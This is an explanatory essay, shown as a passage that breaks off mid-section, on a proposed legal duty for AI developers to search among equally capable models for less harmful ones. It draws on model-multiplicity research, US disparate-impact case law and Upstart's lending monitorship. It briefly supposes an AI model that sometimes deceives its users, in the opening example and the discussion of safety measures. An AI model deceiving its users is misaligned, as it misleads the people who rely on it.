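# Requiring AI developers to search among equally capable models for safer ones

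## What the duty would require and the argument for it

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems usually train and test many versions of a model before choosing one to release. Suppose the chosen version performs well but does some harm, such as turning down creditworthy women more often than creditworthy men, or sometimes deceiving its users. Another version, which the developer may not have trained yet, might be just as capable and do less harm. The duty would require the developer to look for it.

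US law has no general rule on whether developers must search for safer models among equally capable ones. Discrimination law comes close to one, because a firm can lose in court if its practice falls more heavily on a legally protected group and another practice would have served the same purpose with less harm. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) built on that rule in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* to argue that lenders, employers and landlords should have a duty to search, meaning a legal obligation to make a reasonable, documented effort to find less harmful alternatives before deployment. Their proposal covers only discrimination, but their reasoning, if sound, may also apply to developers of general-purpose AI models, which cause quite different kinds of harm.

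### How one recipe yields many models

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, an algorithm runs through example data many times and adjusts the parameters to reduce the model's error. In a neural network, the type of model behind most current AI, the parameters usually start at random values and the data arrive in random order. A number called the seed determines these random choices, so the same training procedure produces a different model when the seed changes. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model at one point in its training, and a single run can produce many. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained small language models of five sizes, using nine new seeds for each size, and saved 154 checkpoints from every run, about 7,000 in all.

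The language models behind chatbots are trained in two stages. In pretraining, the long first stage, the model learns to predict text. Post-training then shapes how the model responds and acts. The developer makes further choices at both stages, and each choice increases the number of possible versions. Any version that the developer could deploy is a candidate model. The baseline model is the one the developer would deploy if it searched no further.

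Statisticians have long observed that many candidate models tend to perform equally well. Breiman (2001) named this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses report the same facts but tell very different stories about them. His simplest example was a search for the best five predictors out of thirty. Of the roughly 140,000 combinations, many usually come within 1% of the smallest error, and each implies that different variables matter. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times from random starting values and found 32 distinct solutions, all with about the same test error.

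Computer scientists now speak of model multiplicity: the existence of many models that perform equally well on a task but differ in their individual outputs or other behaviour. The models that tie in this way make up the Rashomon set. Let F be a class of models, let L(f) be the loss of a model f (a measure of its error), and let L* be the lowest loss that any model in the class achieves. Then

R(ε) = { f ∈ F : L(f) ≤ L* + ε }

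The set contains every model whose loss is at most the best loss plus ε. If the best model errs in 18% of cases and ε is two percentage points, the set includes every model that errs in 20% of cases or fewer. The class these models come from can be narrow or wide. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) allows it to be decision trees of a fixed depth, for instance, or a mixture of several types of model. A wider class gives a developer more models to search.

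Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, measure the margin from a reference model, such as a decision rule that a hospital already uses, rather than from the best possible model, which nobody knows. This suits a legal duty better because the developer knows its own baseline.

ε is the equivalence margin, the largest difference in performance at which two models still count as equally good. The mathematics does not determine its size. Some of the technical literature deals with differences as small as that between 97.8989% and 97.8990% accuracy. Black and colleagues would count two models as equivalent if the organisation that deploys them would find them interchangeable in practice. A larger margin brings in more alternatives, but the developer may have to give up more performance.

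Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 neural networks that differed only in their random choices. In one pool, trained on a standard task of sorting photographs into ten categories, average accuracy was 86.7%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. Yet the networks made different predictions on individual cases, and the researchers concluded that models in a Rashomon set are not interchangeable. Models in larger sets did not reliably disagree more. Varying only the networks' starting values often produced fewer near-best models, but more disagreement among them, than varying the order of the data. The number of equally good models is therefore a poor guide to how much a search among them would gain.

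Models that perform equally well can differ in more than their predictions. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) reviewed 80 papers and proposed a broader definition, under which two models exhibit multiplicity if they match within a margin on every chosen measure of performance and differ by more than a margin on some other measure. That other measure could be fairness or robustness, and the definition does not exclude a tendency to deceive. However, only about 24% of the papers reviewed went beyond differences in predictions and in explanations of predictions.

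### Two lending models with the same accuracy

An example adapted from Black and colleagues shows why multiplicity matters to the law. A bank has 200 applicants, 100 men and 100 women, and half of each group are creditworthy. Model A wrongly approves 20 men and wrongly rejects 20 women. In each group, Model B wrongly approves 10 applicants and wrongly rejects 10.

| | Men approved | Women approved | Wrong decisions | Accuracy | Selection-rate gap |
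|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 30% | 40 of 200 | 80% | 40 points |
| Model B | 50% | 50% | 40 of 200 | 80% | 0 points |

The selection-rate gap is the difference between the two groups' rates of favourable decisions. The bank has no commercial reason to prefer Model A. Both models approve 20 people who will not repay and reject 20 who would, so the bank's losses should be much the same even if a bad loan costs it far more than a lost customer. But the choice matters a great deal to the applicants. Model A rejects 20 of the 50 creditworthy women and none of the creditworthy men, while Model B rejects 10 of each, so some men would lose by a switch to Model B.

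The two models can tie because an error rate measures only how many mistakes a model makes, so the mistakes can fall on different people. Forty mistakes can be distributed among 200 people in more than 10⁴² ways, though this figure overstates the developer's options because not every distribution corresponds to a model that training would produce. The room for improvement also shrinks as accuracy rises. With groups like these, the largest gap that mistakes can create is twice the error rate, or 40 points when the model errs in 20% of cases and 10 points when it errs in 5%. Black and colleagues accept that a perfect model would leave no errors to redistribute, but reasonably reply that the models lenders and employers use are far from perfect.

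The gap in Model A's approvals is a disparate impact, meaning that a neutral practice disproportionately harms a legally protected group, whatever the intent. A disparate-impact case has three steps, which rest on decades of statutes and court rulings. A woman whom Model A rejected would first show that it approves far fewer women than men. The bank would then have to show business necessity, the defence that the practice serves a legitimate need, presumably predicting repayment in this case. The woman could still win by proving that there is a less discriminatory alternative (LDA), a practice or model that serves the same purpose with a smaller disparate impact. Model B would qualify. In employment cases, according to *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025), the defendant must also be able to find the alternative without undue hardship. But the woman does not have Model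 B. She lacks the bank's data and probably the skill and computing power to train a rival model. The bank has all of these but had no reason to look for a less discriminatory model. A duty to search would give it a reason to do so before it rejected anyone.

### The argument in four premises

The argument for such a duty comes down to four premises:

1. A harm is not justified if an equally good option avoids it.
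2. Such options exist.
3. The developer can find them at reasonable cost.
4. The developer can measure the harm well enough to compare models.

If all four premises hold, a developer that releases a harmful model without looking for a better one has imposed a harm for no good reason, and the law may fairly require it to look. The support for these premises comes mostly from discrimination in lending, hiring and housing, so extending the argument to safety requires new evidence for each premise.

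The argument about justification is the one that applies best outside civil rights law. Black and colleagues observe that it makes little sense to call a model "necessary" if a reasonable search would have uncovered an equally effective one with less disparate effect. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) notes that a bank will find it harder to justify refusing a loan when an equally accurate model would have approved it. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) raises the same problem in medicine, where one model may recommend monitoring for a patient whom another, just as accurate on average, would send to intensive care. That harm is to the patient's safety, whether or not the patient belongs to a protected group. Civil rights statutes already specify which harm counts, but for many harms of a general-purpose model, lawmakers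 would have to decide that first. They would also have to define "equally good" for a product with thousands of uses, since a version that matches the baseline at programming may be worse at translation.

The claim that alternatives exist is well supported in lending. Black and colleagues hold that a less discriminatory model "almost always" exists, because the set of equally accurate models is usually large and a developer who was not looking for the fairest one is very unlikely to have found it. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, explains that these large sets come from noise, meaning outcomes that the available data cannot fully determine. Two borrowers with identical records may behave differently, so no model can predict very well, and many quite different models perform equally well. Rudin adds that the effect may be weaker in problems without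 noise, and counts language among them. This is a serious reason not to apply the lending evidence to language models.

Ties do occur among language models. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for a three-billion-parameter language model trained from three seeds. The argument also needs models that tie in this way to differ in safety, which is a separate question. The arithmetic of the lending example doesn't help answer it. In that example, the same decisions determine both accuracy and the selection-rate gap, so the error rate limits how much of the gap mistakes can create. But a language model's tendency to deceive may have little to do with its score on a programming test.

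Developers already train and compare many candidates, so testing them for one more property would add only modestly to the cost. No developer could search exhaustively, however. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (Heilmann, Corbucci and Cerrato, 2026) calls it computationally infeasible to identify every model in a Rashomon set. The usual substitute is to retrain from new random starting points, discarding models that fall outside the margin, until there are enough. This is affordable for a lender's model. But for a frontier model, a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time, repeating the pretraining even once would be enormously expensive, so a realistic search would have to rely largely on checkpoints and variants of post-training.

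Ganesh and colleagues point to a less obvious drawback of selecting among many models, the risk of overfitting. The chosen model may have done best on a particular test by luck and do no better in use, so a careful developer must check it again on new data. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) attributes much of the scepticism about such a duty to the fear that a search could go on forever, since one more attempt might always find a better model. Answering that fear requires a definition of a sufficient search.

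Measurement looks like the weakest of the four when applied to safety. Discrimination can be measured by a selection-rate gap, which is just one percentage subtracted from another. Yet Laufer and Raghavan (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, found that formal definitions of a less discriminatory model face fundamental difficulties without data held out from training. They concluded that no purely quantitative definition is adequate and that the law must instead use a standard of reasonableness.

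Language models are harder to measure. When van der Wal and colleagues compared gender bias across seeds, the scores varied widely, and they attributed the variation to unreliable tests rather than to real differences between the models. A developer that chose the "least biased" of those models would probably have been choosing at random. Harms that appear only in rare or unusual situations are even harder to measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that reliable safety testing before release has become harder.

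### Searching, adopting and recording

A duty to search requires the developer only to look for less harmful candidates. A separate duty to adopt would require it to deploy what it finds in place of the baseline, and a duty to record would require it to keep an account of the candidates it compared, the results, and its reasons for stopping the search where it did. A bank could fulfill the duties to search and record by training Model B and filing the results, but if it kept using Model A, the women it rejects would be no better off.

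A duty only to adopt better models discourages companies from looking for them. A bank that never trains Model B, for example, has nothing to adopt. A duty to search removes this incentive, but without a duty to adopt, the search can become a formality.

The obligations also depend on the premises to different degrees. Recording depends on them least, because a developer that found nothing, or could not measure the harm reliably, can still record that. Searching is worth requiring only if it is reasonably likely to find better candidates at an acceptable cost. Adoption depends on the premises most, because the measured difference in harm has to be real and someone has to set the equivalence margin beforehand. Without a preset margin, the developer can reject any alternative that scores even a tenth of a point lower on capability.

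Black and colleagues would require firms to search for less discriminatory models, to have a process for deciding when to adopt one, and to document why they stopped searching. Firms would not have to find the least discriminatory model that exists, since doing so is often impossible. A firm that searched properly and found no alternative would still have met its duty. A regulator or court would need the firm's documentation to distinguish it from a firm that never searched.

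## Court rulings on less discriminatory alternatives

Three federal statutes allow claims like that of the woman rejected by the bank's Model A. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers employment, the Fair Housing Act covers rentals, home sales and mortgages, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers lending. The business necessity defence is worded differently under each. An employer must show that its practice is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity", a landlord must show that it is necessary to a substantial and legitimate interest, and a lender must show that it "meets a legitimate business need". Under all three, a defendant that proves this defence can still lose because of a less discriminatory alternative.

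For fifty years courts have disagreed about who must show that a less discriminatory alternative exists, and about how good and how cheap it must be. Most rulings come from the regional federal courts of appeals, known as circuits. A circuit's decisions bind only the lower courts in its region, so circuits can contradict each other for decades.

### Who must show that an alternative exists

Disparate-impact law began with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). A North Carolina power company had reserved its skilled jobs for white workers until 1965. After that, anyone who wanted to transfer into those jobs had to match the national median score on two tests, one of general intelligence and one of mechanical comprehension. Neither test measured the ability to learn a particular job. The Supreme Court held unanimously that Title VII forbids tests that are discriminatory in effect, whatever the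 employer's intent, unless the employer shows that they relate to the job. The Court did not decide whether an employer could keep a job-related test when a fairer one would work as well.

The Fourth Circuit appeals court answered within four months, in *Robinson v. Lorillard Corporation* (1971). Until 1962, Lorillard's tobacco plant in Greensboro, North Carolina, had hired Black workers only into the four departments with the worst jobs and the lowest pay. Seniority counted only within a department, so a Black worker who later moved to a better one started again with no seniority there. The court held that such a practice is a business necessity only if its purpose is compelling enough to override the racial impact, the practice achieves that purpose, and no acceptable alternative would achieve it better, or "equally well with a lesser differential racial impact".

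The last condition made the absence of alternatives part of the employer's defence. By 1974 the Fifth, Sixth and Eighth Circuits had adopted it too. If it were still the settled rule everywhere, a duty to search would need little argument, since a defendant can hardly prove that no alternative exists without having looked for one. But Lorillard did not have to search, because it already had a better alternative. Apart from a provision protecting the wages of workers who transferred, the seniority system that the trial court imposed was one the company had proposed to its union in 1968.

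The U.S. Supreme Court began to shift the burden to the other side in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975). Workers at a paper mill in Roanoke Rapids, North Carolina, challenged the general tests the company used to screen people for skilled jobs. Four months before the trial, the company hired an expert to show that the tests predicted performance. He spent half a day at the plant and designed a study of 105 employees, only four of them Black. The Court found the study defective in several ways, and the company lost on that ground.

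The justices remarked in passing that even if the study had been sound, the workers could still have shown that other tests, without a similar racial effect, would also serve the employer's legitimate interest. This remark became the third step of a disparate-impact case, at which the plaintiff bears the burden of proof. The Court never applied it to the mill, and although it cited *Lorillard* on other points, it did not mention the Fourth Circuit's rule on alternatives. Black and colleagues take this silence to mean that the older rule survived, which is possible but offers weak support for a new obligation.

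The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures contain the closest existing rule to a duty to search. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, issued them in 1978 with three other federal agencies. Under section 1607.3(B), an employer conducting a validity study, which is a statistical check that a test measures what a job requires, should also investigate suitable alternatives with as little adverse impact as possible and make "a reasonable effort to become aware of" them. If two procedures are "substantially equally valid", the employer should use the one with less adverse impact. The employer should also record the alternatives it investigated and the available evidence of their impact.

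These clauses cover searching, adopting and recording, and they set the same standard of reasonable effort that Black and colleagues propose for algorithms. They carry less legal weight than their wording suggests. In *Albemarle*, the justices observed that an earlier set of EEOC guidelines did not have the status of regulations, though they gave them "great deference". Judges do not always defer, and in the litigation that led to the First Circuit's *Jones v. City of Boston* (2016), the appeals court refused to let an EEOC rule of thumb decide whether a disparity was large enough to matter. The Justice Department has since issued an opinion attacking disparate-impact guidelines. *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, by former EEOC chair Burrows (2026), disputes that opinion.

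*Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989) made the plaintiff's task much harder. At salmon canneries in Alaska, nonwhite workers held most of the unskilled jobs and white workers most of the better-paid ones. The Supreme Court put the burden of proof on the workers, even on business necessity, and set a strict standard for any alternative they proposed. Congress overturned both parts of the ruling in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which returned the burden of proving business necessity to employers and left plaintiffs with the burden of demonstrating an alternative.

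Congress avoided defining what counts as an alternative, however. A plaintiff must demonstrate one in accordance with the law "as it existed on June 4, 1989", the day before the *Wards Cove* decision. That law was unclear, because the Supreme Court had decided only a handful of disparate-impact cases and no majority opinion in them had explained what an alternative practice was.

Some judges continued to treat alternatives as part of the employer's defence. The best-known example is the Eighth Circuit's *Bradley v. Pizzaco of Nebraska, Inc.* (1993). Langston Bradley challenged a Domino's rule against beards because many Black men have a skin condition that makes shaving difficult or impossible. The court had found in an earlier appeal that the rule had a disparate impact, and it now held that Domino's had to prove both a compelling need for the rule and the lack of an effective alternative.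 Domino's failed because it could easily have made an exception for men with the condition. The case is uncertain evidence of what the 1991 Act means, since one of the questions on appeal was whether the Act applied.

The same court ruled similarly in *EEOC v. Dial Corp.* (2006), which concerned a strength test that sharply reduced the hiring of women at a sausage factory. The company argued that the plaintiff had the burden of proof on alternatives. The court held that an employer must show that its test is needed, and therefore that other measures could not produce the same results. Dial could not show this, partly because injuries had begun to fall before it introduced the test.

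A safety rule with a stronger justification fared better. In *Fitzpatrick v. City of Atlanta* (1993), the Eleventh Circuit upheld a fire department's ban on beards because a respirator has to seal against the face, according to an account from Marquette University Law School. An exception to the ban might have led to a firefighter's death, whereas a pizza company could have made one at very little cost.

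In the employment cases that favour placing a burden on the defendant, as in *Lorillard*, the alternative was already apparent. Domino's needed only to think of a medical exemption, and Dial had other safety measures in place. These rulings show that an employer may have to explain why it passed over an obvious option, but they don't establish that it must search for one that nobody has thought of.

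### The burden in housing and credit

Housing law once offered firmer support. In *Resident Advisory Board v. Rizzo* (1977), a case about Philadelphia's obstruction of a public-housing project in a white neighbourhood, the Third Circuit held that a defendant must show that no alternative would serve its interest with less discriminatory impact. If the defendant did so, the plaintiffs could still try to prove that one existed. The court again placed the initial burden on the defendant in *Mt. Holly Gardens Citizens in Action v. Township of Mount Holly* (2011), which concerned the redevelopment of a largely Black and Hispanic neighbourhood in New Jersey. The Second Circuit agreed, while the Sixth, Eighth and Tenth put the burden on plaintiffs.

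The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which enforces the Fair Housing Act, also hesitated. In 1995 it proposed barring the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac from using a factor with a disparate result unless there was no less discriminatory alternative. It withdrew the language after Freddie Mac and the Mortgage Bankers Association objected. HUD's 2013 rule required plaintiffs to prove that a less discriminatory alternative existed, because this "does not require either party to prove a negative". HUD kept the burden on plaintiffs when it rewrote the rule in defendants' favour in 2020 and when it restored the 2013 version in 2023.

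The Supreme Court confirmed in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015) that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact. The plaintiff had accused a state agency of concentrating tax credits for low-income housing in Black neighbourhoods. The justices wrote that a court may reject a defendant's justification only if it finds that the plaintiff has shown an available alternative. The Third Circuit's rule is hard to reconcile with that sentence.

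HUD's point about proving a negative is a good objection to the *Lorillard* rule, at least if one reads the rule literally. No employer could examine every possible seniority system. The objection is much weaker against the Guidelines' standard, because an employer can prove that it made a reasonable effort without proving that nothing better exists.

Courts have issued very few rulings on less discriminatory alternatives in lending, where predictive models matter most. The Supreme Court has never directly decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers disparate impact, although lower courts have consistently assumed or held that it does. The Federal Reserve proposed guidance in December 1994 under which a credit scoring system with a disparate impact could break the law unless it was a business necessity "with no less discriminatory alternative available". It dropped the proposal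 six months later, after commenters uniformly expressed concern about how it described the burden of proof. The official interpretation of the lending regulation now follows Title VII, which suggests that a rejected applicant has to identify the alternative.

### How good and how cheap the alternative must be

Courts and agencies have used at least half a dozen formulas for how well an alternative must perform.

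| Authority | Field | Standard for an alternative |
|---|---|---|
| *Robinson v. Lorillard* (1971) | Employment | Achieves the purpose "equally well" |
| Uniform Guidelines (1978) | Employment | "Substantially equally valid" |
| *Watson* plurality (1988), *Wards Cove* (1989) | Employment | "Equally as effective", with cost taken into account |
| *Fitzpatrick v. City of Atlanta* (1993) | Employment | Comparably effective |
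| *Adams v. City of Chicago* (2006) | Employment | "Of substantially equal validity" |
| Bank examiners' procedures (2009) | Credit | "Approximately equally effective" in one place, "equally effective" in another |
| HUD rules of 2013 and 2023 | Housing | Serves the defendant's interest; need not be equally effective |
| HUD rule of 2020 | Housing | Equally effective, without materially greater costs |

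The strictest employment standard for alternatives comes from *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988). Clara Watson, a Black bank employee, applied for four promotions, and each time her white supervisors used their own judgement and chose a white candidate. Justice O'Connor wrote that the cost and other burdens of an alternative help determine whether it would be "equally as effective" as the employer's own practice. Only three other justices joined that part of her opinion, so it did not bind lower courts. A majority adopted the standard a year later in *Wards Cove*, but Congress then nullified it.

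Black and colleagues conclude that an alternative to an employer's practice now need only be comparably effective. The history supports their reading, since it would be odd for Congress to overturn the equal-effectiveness standard and leave it in force. But some courts still require equal effectiveness, and in 2016 the First Circuit cited O'Connor's opinion as authority for taking cost into account.

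HUD rejected the "equally effective" standard in 2013 on the grounds that housing practices are more varied than employment practices and often hard to quantify. This reasoning applies less well to predictive models, whose performance developers measure to several decimal places. HUD's stricter 2020 rule had little practical effect because a federal court stayed it and the next administration withdrew it.

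In the terms of model multiplicity, all these phrases are attempts to set the equivalence margin, ε, but none includes a number. Read literally, "equally effective" sets the margin at zero, so a bank could reject a fairer model that was a hundredth of a point less accurate. "Comparably effective" allows a margin above zero but doesn't indicate its size.

The Federal Housing Finance Agency, which supervises Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, came closer than any of the courts to comparing two models. Its 2021 guidance bulletin gives the example of automated underwriting software that uses a factor that significantly lowers acceptance rates for Black borrowers. If the factor only marginally improves risk prediction, the lender breaks the law by keeping it, because the same model without the factor is a less discriminatory alternative. In another example, a model demands higher credit scores in certain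 cities. The lender must drop this requirement if it would lose only a minimal amount by doing so and doesn't otherwise treat cities differently. Both examples accept a small loss of performance in exchange for a large reduction in harm.

Legal authorities differ on how much weight to give a defendant's costs, from almost none to a considerable amount. The Fourth Circuit recognised that a new seniority system might add to Lorillard's administrative costs, but held that avoiding the expense of change cannot justify discrimination. In 1991 the Third Circuit similarly rejected a New Jersey town's argument that it would have more applications to process if it stopped hiring only its own residents.

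A 1971 EEOC decision was more flexible. The agency wrote that there was a limit to what an employer had to spend on reasonable alternatives, but that the limit rose in direct proportion to the impact. This approach seems the most useful for a duty that might extend beyond discrimination, because it ties the effort a firm must make to the harm at stake.

In *Lopez v. City of Lawrence* (2016), Black and Hispanic police officers in Massachusetts challenged written exams for promotion to sergeant and proposed other ways of assessing candidates. The First Circuit ruled against them. Black and colleagues cite the case as an example of a high cost counting against an alternative that might not have reduced the disparity anyway.

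Regulators have sometimes asked for more than courts have. In settlements with the financing arms of Honda and Toyota in 2015 and 2016, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau objected to policies that let car dealers add to a borrower's interest rate. It listed three alternative policies, each of which would have cost the lenders interest revenue. Because the companies settled, no judge decided whether the law required them to give up that revenue.

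All of these authorities deal with the cost of adopting an alternative that someone has already identified. How much a firm should spend looking for one is a separate question, and it may be the more important one for an AI developer. Model B costs the bank nothing extra once it exists, so almost all the expense is in training and testing candidates to look for it.

### Speculative alternatives and the evidence that defeats them

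A plaintiff must also prove that the alternative would work, and many fail to. The Sixth Circuit rejected a challenge to a Memphis promotion test because the plaintiffs had no data showing that simulations would be as valid and less discriminatory. The Ninth Circuit dismissed a case against an Arizona water district in 2021 because the plaintiffs argued for their alternatives but offered no evidence. When opponents of New York City's sale of community gardens said that the city could build on other lots nearby, the Second Circuit called the statement conclusory.

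Courts may reject an alternative even when there is evidence that it has worked in practice. In *Hardie v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2017), the plaintiff wanted the association to return to an older, milder rule on coaches with criminal convictions. The Ninth Circuit rejected this alternative despite evidence that the old rule had worked just as well. Other courts have accepted a defendant's past practice, or a competitor's, as relevant proof.

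*Lopez* creates a difficulty for the argument from model multiplicity. The First Circuit required the officers to show that their kind of alternative would have had less adverse impact in their case, not just that it generally tends to. The claim that a less discriminatory model "almost always" exists also describes a general tendency, however well supported. A rejected borrower who proved it would not yet have identified an alternative, so under *Lopez* she would probably lose.

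*Jones v. City of Boston* gives the most detailed account of what a plaintiff needs to show. From 1999 to 2006, Boston's police department tested the hair of thousands of officers, cadets and applicants for drugs. More than 99% of white people and more than 98% of Black people tested negative. The difference of about one percentage point was statistically significant, which was enough for the first step.

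The ten plaintiffs, all Black, had tested positive for cocaine. Nine lost a job or a job offer, and the tenth received an unpaid suspension. Their experts testified that the test could not always distinguish drug use from contact with drugs in the environment, and that Black hair is more likely to absorb and keep such contamination, especially after certain cosmetic treatments.

At the second step, the First Circuit found that the test clearly served the department's needs, because the overwhelming majority of results were negative and nobody disputed them. A test can be a business necessity even if it is far from perfect. The court left the question of whether alternatives existed to the third step. Under this approach, a lender with an accurate model could complete its defence without having to say whether it had looked for a fairer one.

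Under the plaintiffs' alternative, the department would still have given everyone the hair test, but those who tested positive would then have taken a series of random urine tests, and the department would have punished only those who failed one. The judges thought a jury could find this equally effective. It would produce the same results as before, except that it would clear people who had probably not used cocaine.

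The department also already relied on urine tests. Officers who tested positive could keep their jobs if they admitted drug use, served a 45-day suspension, went through rehabilitation and took random urine tests for three years. The department had accepted that expense, so it could not easily claim that the alternative cost too much.

The department also argued that the plaintiffs needed a new statistical study to prove that the alternative would have a smaller impact. The court disagreed. If an employer hired people by height and so excluded many women, it would be obvious without a study that tossing a coin would exclude fewer. Likewise, if the hair test gave false positives to some Black officers and the urine tests would have corrected them, fewer Black officers would have lost their jobs. The court held that a jury could believe this, without deciding whether it was true, and sent the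 case back to the trial court.

A plaintiff with a rival model would have an easier time, because she could run both models on the same past applicants and compare the results. But the ruling in *Jones* would not help her get one.

### When a firm has refused an alternative

Under the Civil Rights Act of 1991, a plaintiff must show both that an alternative exists and that the employer "refuses to adopt" it. The most important question in these cases for a duty to search is whether a company can refuse an alternative it has never heard of.

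In *Jones*, the First Circuit considered several readings of what it means for an employer to refuse an alternative. On the narrowest, an employer refuses an alternative only if it knows that the alternative would meet its needs with less disparate impact. The Supreme Court had leaned toward this reading in *Albemarle* when it called proof of an alternative evidence of "pretext", meaning that the employer's stated reason concealed an intention to discriminate. The First Circuit rejected it because it would require proof of intentional discrimination in every such case, which disparate-impact law does not. At least two readings remained. An employer might refuse an alternative only if someone had proposed it, or it might refuse one simply by not using it when it was available.

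Both sides in *Jones* relied on Seventh Circuit decisions, including *Adams v. City of Chicago* (2006). The minority officers in *Adams* argued that the city should have promoted some sergeants on merit and not only on exam scores. They lost because they had not shown that a valid merit system was available when the city made the promotions. The Seventh Circuit held that a plaintiff must demonstrate a viable alternative and give the employer an opportunity to adopt it. The judges in *Jones* followed this approach "by default (rather than by decision)", because neither side had seriously argued for another.

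In June 2003 Dr. Kidwell, a scientist working for the plaintiffs, signed a statement that recommended following up the hair test with urine tests. Plaintiffs whom the department punished after it received the statement could go to trial over this alternative, but those it had punished earlier could not, even though the same urine tests might have cleared both groups. The plaintiffs did not claim that the alternative had been available any sooner, so the court never considered whether the department should have thought of it without being told.

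If other courts adopt the same rule, a lender that has never trained a fairer model is safe from liability until someone presents it with one. If a fairer model's availability were enough for liability, lenders would lose that protection, and firms would have a strong reason to search even without a new duty to do so. No party in *Jones* argued for that interpretation, and the court left the question open.

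### Algorithms in court

Black and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no court had yet addressed whether a firm must search for less discriminatory models. Two well-known cases about algorithms ran for years without reaching the issue.

In *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions*, Mary Louis, a Black woman with a government housing voucher, was refused an apartment in Massachusetts after SafeRent's software gave her a low score. She and the other plaintiffs alleged that the score had a disparate impact on Black and Hispanic applicants, in part because it relied on credit history and ignored vouchers, which cover much of the rent. In July 2023 a federal judge allowed disparate-impact claims against SafeRent to proceed. In a settlement the judge approved in November 2024, SafeRent agreed to pay more than $2 million and to stop scoring applicants with vouchers for five years unless an independent organisation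 validated the score. Because the case settled, an obvious alternative, a model that took vouchers into account, was never tested at trial.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software to screen applicants, and that all of them rejected him. In July 2024 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she allowed the age-discrimination claims to go forward on behalf of applicants across the country. Neither ruling addressed less discriminatory alternatives, but the first matters to a duty to search for them because the company that builds a model is usually the only one able to train another.

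Existing doctrine therefore gives solid support for holding a firm liable under any of the three statutes if it knows of a practical alternative that works as well and does less harm, but refuses to adopt it. For models, evidence of that knowledge may be in the firm's own files. If the bank had trained Model B and set it aside, the rejected model might be evidence that the bank knew of a fairer way to serve its purpose and declined to use it, as *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) points out.

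A duty to look for unknown alternatives has support in *Lorillard*, the Eighth Circuit's employment cases, the Third Circuit's housing cases and one section of the Uniform Guidelines. The third step from *Albemarle*, the text of the 1991 Act, HUD's 2013 rule and the Supreme Court's language in *Inclusive Communities* weigh against it. These conflicting authorities discourage searching, because a bank that trains and compares many candidate models may create the evidence that makes it lose in court.

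## The search for a fairer lending model at Upstart

Lenders have good reason to keep comparisons between candidate models private, so outsiders rarely see a search for a fairer model. The best-documented exception is Upstart, a California company whose software determines which consumer loan applicants its partner banks approve and at what interest rate. Between 2020 and 2024, the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax looked for less discriminatory versions of Upstart's model and published four reports on its findings.

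### The complaint and the agreement

Upstart launched its platform in 2014 to reach borrowers with little credit history. Its model used more than 1,500 variables. Most were the usual contents of a credit file, but some concerned education. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, published a test of Upstart's website. The center requested quotes for a hypothetical 24-year-old New Yorker refinancing $30,000 of student loans and changed only the college. According to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021), the first of the four reports, a graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, would have paid $3,499 more over the life of the loan than a graduate of New York University. Upstart replied that changes during the test to its model and to the credit report behind the quotes explained about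 half of the differences.

Upstart's answers to an inquiry by Democratic senators showed that it had sorted roughly 2,700 colleges into eight groups, mainly by their students' average scores on admission tests, and that more than 95% of historically Black colleges fell in the bottom half. Upstart then dropped the test scores and grouped colleges by their graduates' incomes. It also adjusted the figures so that colleges where one minority group made up at least 80% of students ranked the same, on average, as other colleges.

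In December 2020 the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, agreed with Upstart to appoint Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. Under the NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *Auditing Agreement* (2020), Upstart would pay up to $1.75 million for the work and adopt any less discriminatory alternative the monitor recommended, provided the alternative predicted as well as the existing model. In return, the two groups promised not to sue Upstart for lending discrimination while the agreement lasted. If Upstart refused a recommendation, the groups could end the agreement and regain the right to sue, but could not ask a court to make Upstart comply. The public reports could not disclose Upstart's specific results on any test.

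### How the monitor measured disparities

Upstart's software works in three stages. A machine-learning model predicts how likely each applicant is to default or to repay early, which costs the lender interest. A pricing engine converts the predictions into an interest rate. The software then rejects the applicant if the rate exceeds every eligible bank's maximum.

Lenders outside the mortgage market usually don't know their applicants' race, so the monitor relied on estimates from Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. This method uses a person's surname and location to calculate the probability that they belong to each racial or ethnic group. An applicant with a 50% chance of being Black and a 50% chance of being white counted half toward each group. The estimates for Native American and multiracial applicants were too unreliable to use, so the monitor did not test for disparities affecting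 them.

The monitor compared two groups by dividing one approval rate by the other instead of using the selection-rate gap. In the earlier lending example, the ratio for women is 0.43 under Model A and 1 under Model B. The monitor treated a ratio below 0.90 as a disparity large enough to require a search.

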